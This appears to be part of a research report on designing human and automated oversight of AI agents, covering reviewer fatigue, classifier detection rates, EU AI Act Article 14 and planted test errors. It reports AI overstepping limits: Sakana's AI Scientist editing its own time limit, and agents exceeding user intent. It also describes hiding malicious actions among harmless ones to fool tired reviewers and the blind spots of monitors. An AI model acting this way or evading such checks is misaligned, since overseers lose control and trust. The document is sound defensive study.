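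Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what happens when a reviewer tires. A program gave each of 125 actions by a coding agent a risk score and sent those above a threshold to the reviewer. After $\ell$ reviews, the reviewer's probability of catching a dangerous action was

$$r(\ell) = \max\left(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\; \ell - C)\right).$$

The reviewer is perfect for the first $C$ reviews, then gets two percentage points worse with each further one until reliability reaches 20%.

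| Reviews before tiring ($C$) | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In Turan's simulation, sending every action to the reviewer was always worse than sending about two thirds of them. This follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire, as Turan acknowledges, and nobody has fitted the fatigue curve to real reviewers. The simulated reviewer starts out perfect and never recovers after a break, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early on. Turan also chose mostly difficult actions and was the only person to label them. The best share to send for review could be far below 64% for a real agent if the program that scores the risks were better at recognising safe actions.

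An attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In a simulation where the reviewer had a capacity of 25 actions, sending 88% of routine actions for review gave the attacker a 40% chance of success after 50 harmless actions. Sending 26% made the attack fail every time until there were about 100 harmless actions.

The timing of prompts matters as well as their number. *When Should Users Check?* compared intermediate checkpoints with a single check at the end. The checkpoints cut completion time by about 29% when the agent's error came early in the task, made almost no difference for errors in the middle, and added 4.5% for late errors. Each confirmation was also 38% quicker, because people had fewer steps to review. The time saved on early errors is a good reason to put a checkpoint near the start of a long task, when the agent may have misunderstood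 the request.

The method counts only time, so it would treat an unwanted payment and a misplaced item in a shopping cart the same if both took equally long to fix. The paper suggests that future versions include financial and other harms, and that even very accurate agents might always stop before high-stakes actions.

### Having another program check the agent

A designer can also use an automated check, either instead of prompts or alongside them. Anthropic has tested Claude Code's classifier on several sets of actions:

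| What the classifier checked | Result |
|---|---|
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Missed 5.7% |
| The dangerous commands from the experiment with testers | Missed 11% |
| Artificial attacks by the safety company Apollo Research | Missed 12%, then 7% after improvements |
| 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff | Wrongly blocked 0.4% |

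The first row is closest to the mistakes an agent makes in normal use, but it covers only 52 actions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

Sheridan and Parasuraman's approach lets us compare the classifier with a human reviewer. For either one, the expected cost per action is the harm from bad actions that get through, plus the cost of wrongly blocking good actions and the cost of the review itself. For example, the action described earlier saves $5 of time and has a one in 1,000 chance of doing $10,000 of harm. We assume that the classifier costs nothing to run and that a wrong block costs $2.

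| Option | Average gain or loss per action |
|---|---|
| Act without asking | −$5.00 |
| Ask the user (13.6% detection) | −$4.03 |
| Let the classifier check it (89% detection) | +$3.89 |
| Don't act | $0 |

The check makes the action worthwhile in this example, and still would if it missed 17%.

Having a person check commands as well as the classifier adds surprisingly little protection. In the experiment with testers, the two together would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.6%), compared with 937 (89.0%) for the classifier alone. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands the classifier missed. They should have caught about 16 if their mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's, so the two apparently tended to miss the same commands. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, asking such a tester about every action the classifier allows is worthwhile only if the harm would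 exceed about $69,000.

The total of 943 also applies only if the user and the classifier can each stop an action alone. If the user could overrule the classifier, and approved the same commands as the testers, only the 137 commands that both rejected would be stopped. A company that lets users override a block with one click may lose most of the protection. Anthropic has partly dealt with this by creating a category of actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, that the classifier should never approve. Users who want to take one of these actions have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

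Nobody in the experiment stopped the remaining 110 commands. In ordinary use, someone who relies on the classifier sees no prompt when it wrongly allows an action, and may find out only from the damage. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and one of them is harmful, a classifier that misses 11% of harmful actions lets one through about every nine days. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. This catches an agent that keeps attempting forbidden actions, but not a dangerous action that the classifier allows.

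A company that uses an automated check therefore needs someone to look for its failures, for example by reviewing a sample of the actions it allows. The check also works better if it doesn't depend on the agent's account. Anthropic hides the agent's messages from the classifier so that the agent can't persuade it to approve something. It also hides the agent's search results, so the classifier can't tell whether the agent found a job's name in a list or made it up.

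### What the detection rate leaves out

A programmer may not recognise a dangerous command but will know whether they meant "old branches" to include shared ones. The classifier is weakest on this kind of question, since most of the misses Anthropic examined came from misjudging what the user had agreed to. Prompts are therefore most useful when they ask about the user's aims in words the user understands. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* similarly recommends using human judgement where it would change the decision and leaving checks to code when code does them faster and more reliably.

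Some actions are right only because the user chose them. Suppose an agent has written a polite message declining Priya's invitation. Even if nothing is wrong with the message, the user could reasonably object if the agent sent it without asking, because Priya will take it as the user's own decision. The students who were annoyed that an agent had emailed a professor without confirmation may have had a similar objection.

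The test for a prompt can include this as an extra benefit, $v$, the value to the user of making the decision:

$$h\,D\,H + v > c + (1-h)\,F\,R.$$

If the user would gladly spend 20 seconds deciding whether to send the message, $v$ is at least $0.33. The prompt is then worth the user's time even if the agent never makes a mistake. But the value depends on the user actually deciding. Someone who approves forty messages without reading them has little say over them, and might have more by telling the agent once which kinds of invitation to decline.

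Users may also have to answer for what the agent does. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, if a system causes harm and someone questions whether its use was lawful, it will matter how closely the overseer followed the instructions. A person who could be blamed for an action has a strong claim to a say before the agent takes it. Companies should also be careful with approval prompts, because it is unfair to hold users responsible for approving a command they had no realistic way of understanding.

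Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

The duty does not apply yet, because an amendment postponed it a few days before it was due to take effect on 2 August 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, from the law firm Cuatrecasas, it will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products under EU safety law. An agent that screens job applicants would probably fall under the first date, while one that sorts a private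 inbox would normally not be high-risk.

Article 14 calls for oversight that fits the system's risks, autonomy and context, and doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance, where two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The article sets no minimum detection rate, but an employer whose overseers approve nearly everything would have trouble arguing that a prompt before every action makes their oversight effective.

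### When the user's preference should set the level

The user's preference should usually determine whether the agent asks first if the consequences fall on the user and the user understands them. If someone wants to approve every change to their own calendar, the prompts take up only their own time. Horvitz let LookOut's users set their own thresholds for asking and acting, which is a sensible model for such cases. A preference can also decide close cases, like the third row of the prompt table, where the estimates are too rough to show which option is better.

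A user's preference should carry less weight when it rests on a mistaken idea of how reliable the agent is. Participants in *When Should Users Check?* thought shopping was a trivial task and expected to need few checks, although agents often failed at it. Telling users how often the agent fails at a task, and then letting them choose, respects their preference more than acting on their first answer does.

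A user's preference also shouldn't settle what happens to other people. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* distinguishes the person who delegates a task from people who are affected by it and never agreed to anything. A programmer can accept the risk of losing their own branches but can't accept that risk for a colleague. In these cases, the employer or the agent's maker should set a minimum level of protection that users can raise but not lower.

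Applied to an agent that handles email and code, the procedure might produce these settings:

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Who could it harm? | Default | Can the user change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the project's files | Nothing to undo | Hardly anyone | Act | Yes |
| Put a hold in the user's calendar | Yes | The user | Act and report | Yes |
| Send a personal message in the user's name | No | The user and the recipient | Ask | Yes, for kinds of message the user names |
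| Delete branches on a shared server | Only if someone has a copy | Colleagues | List them, but don't delete | Only with the owners' agreement |
| Send company secrets to an outside service | No | The employer and its customers | Don't act | No |

A user who asks for more prompts than this should generally get them, as long as the extra ones don't crowd out the important ones. But the designer shouldn't assume those prompts add protection without measuring which mistakes the user catches. In Yan's experiment, people who wrote their own rules mostly chose "ask" and then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they saw. If a user wants to approve payments personally, the agent should ask every time, but an automated check should first look for a wrong amount or an unknown recipient.

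## Keeping people able to oversee once the agent is in use

A level of automation that suits a team when it starts using an agent may not suit it a year later. People get used to the prompts, lose practice at the work and stop expecting mistakes. Bainbridge proposed remedies for plant operators in the same position: alarms for rare events, automation whose failures are obvious, decisions a person can follow, regular hands-on practice and training in general strategies. The evidence that these would help people who oversee AI agents varies a lot by remedy.

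### Alarms and obvious failures

Bainbridge wanted people to have artificial help when they must notice a rare event quickly, "if necessary even alarms on alarms". Of the remedies, this one has the best evidence for agents. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier stopped far more of the planted dangerous commands than the testers did. Bainbridge also warned that too many flashing red lights confuse operators, and a stream of prompts about harmless commands probably does the same to users.

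For an agent, an alarm on the alarm could be a program that sends the classifier a known dangerous command every day and alerts someone if the classifier allows it. The command would have no way to run. The team would soon learn if an update had broken the classifier, but the test would miss dangers that nobody had thought to include.

People's performance tends to decline gradually under strain, and designers often counted this as an advantage over machines. Bainbridge didn't want computers to imitate it, because a gradual decline is hard to notice. Problems with AI agents can be even harder to notice, because an agent may work around an obstacle without reporting it. Passi and Singh give the example of The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI that automates research. When its experiments exceeded the time limit its developers had set, the system tried to edit the code to extend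 the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A limit the system couldn't edit would have stopped the run visibly.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest testing for this by giving the agent tasks it can't complete, such as summarising a deliberately deleted file. The agent should fail visibly by reporting that the file is missing. If it writes a summary anyway, the test has exposed a dangerous habit while little is at stake. They don't measure how much such tests would help.

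### Decisions a person can follow

Bainbridge argued that if operators have to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and work at a speed they can follow, even if another method is technically better. Otherwise an operator who disagrees with a decision can't trace the steps to find where the disagreement starts.

Agents often make oversight very difficult. Passi and Singh describe a study of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two of the US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

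Passi and Singh did fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society in a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents do ordinary scientific tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the flies. Its answer was close enough to pass, but the lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The team found only by reviewing the agent's steps that it had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to move at about the average speed.

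To catch this, the reviewers had to know why the variation between flies mattered, have a record of what the agent had done, and have time to read it. Someone who checked only the agent's answer would have accepted it.

Another task was to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as standing or swinging. Ryo first looked at a graph of the left and right legs, which should move in opposite directions when a fly walks. The labels could then come from a simple speed cutoff, below which the leg counts as standing. A trained classifier could use more information, but Ryo could see the cutoff on the graph and check it. This is very close to what Bainbridge recommended.

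People can miss an error even when a graph is easy to read. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs and the graph looks plausible. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' clearer display likewise didn't help people catch more wrong answers. An automatic test on a few frames with known labels would be a better safeguard than a readable graph.

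The fieldwork shows what a good review requires, but not how often reviewers succeed. The reviewers were scientists whose job was to examine agents, and they had more knowledge and time than most users. They also reviewed each run after it ended, so they didn't have to step in while the agent was working.

Users could try to prevent errors by giving more detailed instructions. The laboratory team debated how much of the method to put in the prompt. Ryo found that the agent did slightly better with a detailed prompt than with a minimal one, but the detailed prompt cost more to run. Detailed prompts also take work to write, and a user who must spell out every step gains little by delegating the task.

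Passi and Singh conclude that the user can't be solely responsible for oversight. The agent's maker decides what the agent records and whether a user can click on a result to see the steps behind it. The employer decides whether anyone has time to check those steps, and who may stop the agent, withdraw its passwords or demand a rerun. A user without this support may become a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. The argument is sound, but shared responsibility can mean that nobody acts, so each duty needs to be assigned to a named person. The owner of a personal agent has no employer to share these duties with, so the maker has to do more.

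### Practice and general strategies

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift. If that was out of the question, they should practise on a simulator, which could be very simple unless they needed fast, accurate reactions. Mitchell and colleagues similarly want people who oversee agents to do the underlying task regularly without AI.

The case for regular practice by hand is indirect, since the evidence on skill loss is mixed and comes from people doing a task rather than overseeing an agent. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* offers some support from airport security. It reports that several studies have found X-ray screeners need both initial and recurrent training to keep their detection rates high, and that international rules require this training. But screeners practise finding threats, which is what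 their job demands, while a programmer who writes code by hand once a week practises only part of what a reviewer does. The programmer would probably learn more from looking for errors in an agent's old work.

Training also can't cover faults nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge wanted it to teach general strategies rather than set responses, for example by using rare events that the trainer knows about but the trainee doesn't. People who oversee agents could learn to ask what the agent assumed, try a case with a known answer, and compare the agent's report with its log. This seems worthwhile, because most of the failures in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment happened when people checked the wrong thing. It isn't known whether such training would help people catch an unfamiliar kind of error.

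### How airports plant false threats

Airport screeners face an extreme form of the overseer's problem, because real bombs almost never appear. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that people miss more targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do. When targets are rare, people look at fewer objects in each image and become less willing to report a target.

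Many airports respond with threat image projection, which adds a recorded X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners press a button when they see something suspicious, and the system immediately shows whether it was a test. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the false image. The system also alerts screeners when they have missed a false image, as Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) describe in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* gives the aims as showing screeners threats more often, giving them feedback and measuring their performance.

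Measuring screeners' detection with false images works fairly well. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed 1,199,838 false images that 728 screeners at a European airport had seen over four years. The false images appeared in 2.9% of bags. In the airport's covert tests, people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security, and screeners caught 79% of the items. A screener whose detection rate on false images was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test.

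Screeners caught a larger share of the false images than of the real items, so the false images made them look better than they were. An earlier study had found that about a third of such images looked unrealistic. The system also didn't record false alarms in a usable form, so Buser and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the detection rate came from skill and how much from readiness to raise an alarm.

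This study doesn't show whether false images make screeners more attentive. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested that idea with students in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. In one experiment, 32 students searched for a T or an O among similar letters. When the researchers added trials that always contained a target, and gave feedback after each, the students' detection rate on the ordinary trials rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. False alarms didn't increase significantly. Eye tracking showed that the students were less likely to give up before looking at the target.

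The benefit was narrow. In another experiment, students got no better at finding a letter that never appeared in the added trials. The added trials also made up a quarter of the total, far more than the 2.9% of bags at the airport, so a few planted errors a day may help much less. Finding a letter is also very different from understanding a command, so the result may not carry over. If it does, planting commands that wipe a disk would help users notice similar commands, but not an email to the wrong person.

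#### Bainbridge's warning about trust

Bainbridge considered raising the number of failures artificially to keep operators alert, but called it a mistake because operators would stop trusting the system. Airports avoid this problem when they show screeners false threats, because the threat appears to be in a passenger's bag and gives the screener no reason to doubt the X-ray machine. But an error planted in an agent's work looks like the agent's own mistake, and users who see too many may reject good work or redo everything themselves.

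Revealing each test immediately should help, because users can then judge the agent by its real mistakes. It may not solve the problem, though. Becker and colleagues think their added trials worked mainly by making targets seem more common, so the extra attention and the loss of trust could have the same cause. A team can watch for this by counting how often users reject good actions. If that number rises and the agent hasn't changed, there are probably too many planted errors. Some loss of trust is welcome if users already trusted the agent too much.

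Tests can also make people careless. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only in fake images may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that the bag wasn't a test. Users of an agent could likewise come to assume that every alarming command is a test.

### Planting errors in an agent's work

A team could adapt the airport's method as follows:

1. Tell the people who review the agent's work that there will be tests, but not when.
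2. As in Anthropic's experiment, change what the reviewer sees, never what the agent does, so that nothing dangerous can run.
3. Add the error after any automated check, which would otherwise remove most of the tests before a person saw them.
4. Reveal the test as soon as the reviewer answers, then show the real action for a new decision.
5. To test reviews of finished work, plant the error in a copy that nobody can release.
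6. Record the type of error, how many prompts came before it and how often the reviewer refuses ordinary actions.

The errors should come from real incidents, such as a deletion that includes shared branches or an invoice with a missing price. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average detection rate approaches 90%, and it would make sense to replace the easiest errors here at the same point. Tests should be fairly frequent, since the visible failures in Dissanayake and colleagues' study seemed to make people more careful only briefly.

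#### What 50 planted errors can show

Suppose reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, or 60%. A 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed rate (0.6), $n$ is the number of planted errors (50) and $z$ is 1.96. This gives 0.593 ± 0.131, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 72%.

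If the reviewers caught only 24 of 50 the next month, the drop could easily be chance. The team couldn't conclude that the reviewers had got worse unless the number fell to about 20. With 200 planted errors and the same 60% caught, the interval would narrow to between 53% and 67%.

An overall rate can also hide a serious weakness. If ten of the 50 were silent defects and reviewers caught two of those, the detection rate for silent defects could be anywhere from 6% to 51%. A team that worries most about silent defects should plant more of them.

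Fifty errors are too few to rank individuals. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 false images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. They used a standard formula to predict how reliability changes when a test becomes $k$ times as long:

$$r_{\text{new}}=\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}.$$

With half as many images, reliability falls to about 0.54, so almost half of the variation in scores would be due to chance. The usual advice for scores that affect someone's job is a reliability of at least 0.8, and reaching that took 214 images on average. Mitchell and colleagues add that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to evaluate performance. A reviewer who fears a low score can also raise it by refusing more of everything.

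At the airport's rate of 2.9%, a team would go through about 1,700 actions before it had tested 50 of them. A company could do this in weeks, but one person with a personal agent might need a year, so makers would have to combine results from many users who had agreed to take part.

### Getting people to judge for themselves

A team can plant errors to test whether people catch mistakes, but it may also want to help them think. Bainbridge suspected that a display could be too easy to read, because people remember less when they don't have to work anything out. Researchers have since developed "cognitive forcing functions", which make people think before they accept an answer. In examples that Mitchell and colleagues list, reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's, choose when to see it, or answer a question such as "What evidence would change your mind?" An agent that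 cleans up old branches could ask the programmer which ones should go before it shows its own list.

Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which such methods reduced over-reliance on AI. They also mention early evidence that users may like these systems less, which is another reason not to choose an oversight design by its popularity. The methods take time, so they suit a few important decisions better than many routine ones.

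The kind of help matters too. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave people AI assistance in judging whether statements were accurate. They argue that showing people evidence instead of a recommendation made them analyse the question. People did better with help than without it, but no better than the AI alone. The best results came from using the AI's judgement where it was confident and the assisted person's where it wasn't.

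*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, May 2026) shows that help can raise people's accuracy without making them much better at catching the AI's errors. People answered questions that an AI model was unsure about, and some of them saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. On 122 such questions, accuracy rose from 28.4% without help to 38.3% with it, about the same as the model alone (37.7%).

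Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model answered correctly, but by only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. About two thirds of the total gain came from the 38% of questions where the model was right. People also tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct. Overseers add nothing by agreeing with an AI that is right, so a company that looked only at overall accuracy would overestimate how much the help had improved oversight.

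Xu and colleagues also had the model break questions into smaller parts and pass the difficult ones to people. This didn't help people detect deception. Given a suspicious conversation about gardening, the model produced questions about gardening but none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. So an agent under review probably shouldn't choose what its reviewer looks at.

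The participants were members of the public answering test questions with help from a fairly small model, GPT-5-mini. A programmer who knows the project may be much better at overruling an agent. But the study is a good reason to test any aid on cases where the AI is wrong.

### When oversight has become a formality

Mitchell and colleagues suggest several warning signs that a team can find in its logs. Reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or they take no longer when the work gets more complicated. Reviewers disagree with the agent less often, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. Each sign could have a harmless cause, such as a better agent or a more experienced reviewer. Planted errors can help a team check whether reviewers are still paying attention, because an attentive reviewer should catch them however good the agent has become.

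If a person approves everything unread, an action at level 5 of the ten-level scale, where the agent needs a yes before it acts, is in practice at level 7, where it acts and then reports. The team should either accept level 7 or give the person a real part in the decision:

| Warning sign | Change of level |
|---|---|
| Reviewers approve routine, reversible actions within a second or two | Move these actions from level 5 to level 7, so that fewer prompts remain |
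| Reviewers miss planted errors in actions nobody can undo | Move these actions from level 5 to level 3, so that the person has to choose and act |
| Reviewers no longer look at the evidence for important decisions | Stay at level 5 but ask for the reviewer's own answer first, and move to level 3 if that doesn't help |
| Reviewers can no longer do the task or explain what they approved | Do some of the work at level 1, without the agent, and have someone else review the rest |
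| Reviewers and the automated check both miss the same kind of error | Stop the agent from taking that kind of action until a better check exists |

Detection may also fall only late in a session, as it did among Anthropic's testers. A break or a change of reviewer may then be enough, and the agent can hold back irreversible actions until that happens. The European Union limits airport screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray images at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, a doctoral thesis, notes that little is known about how performance changes over time. *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from the Swiss research centre CASRA, cites a study in which screeners got worse after ten minutes when the workload was high. Nobody has established a similar limit for approval prompts, so a team would have to use its planted errors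 to find its own.

These changes are reasonable precautions, but no experiment has tested them as a set. To avoid reacting to chance, a team should decide in advance what result would trigger a change. If it wants reviewers to catch at least half of the planted errors, catching 18 or fewer out of 50 is clear evidence that they fall short, and catching 32 or more is clear evidence that they meet the target. For results in between, the team should run more tests. It can use the same standard to decide when to move an action back to level 5, testing reviewers with errors they haven't seen.
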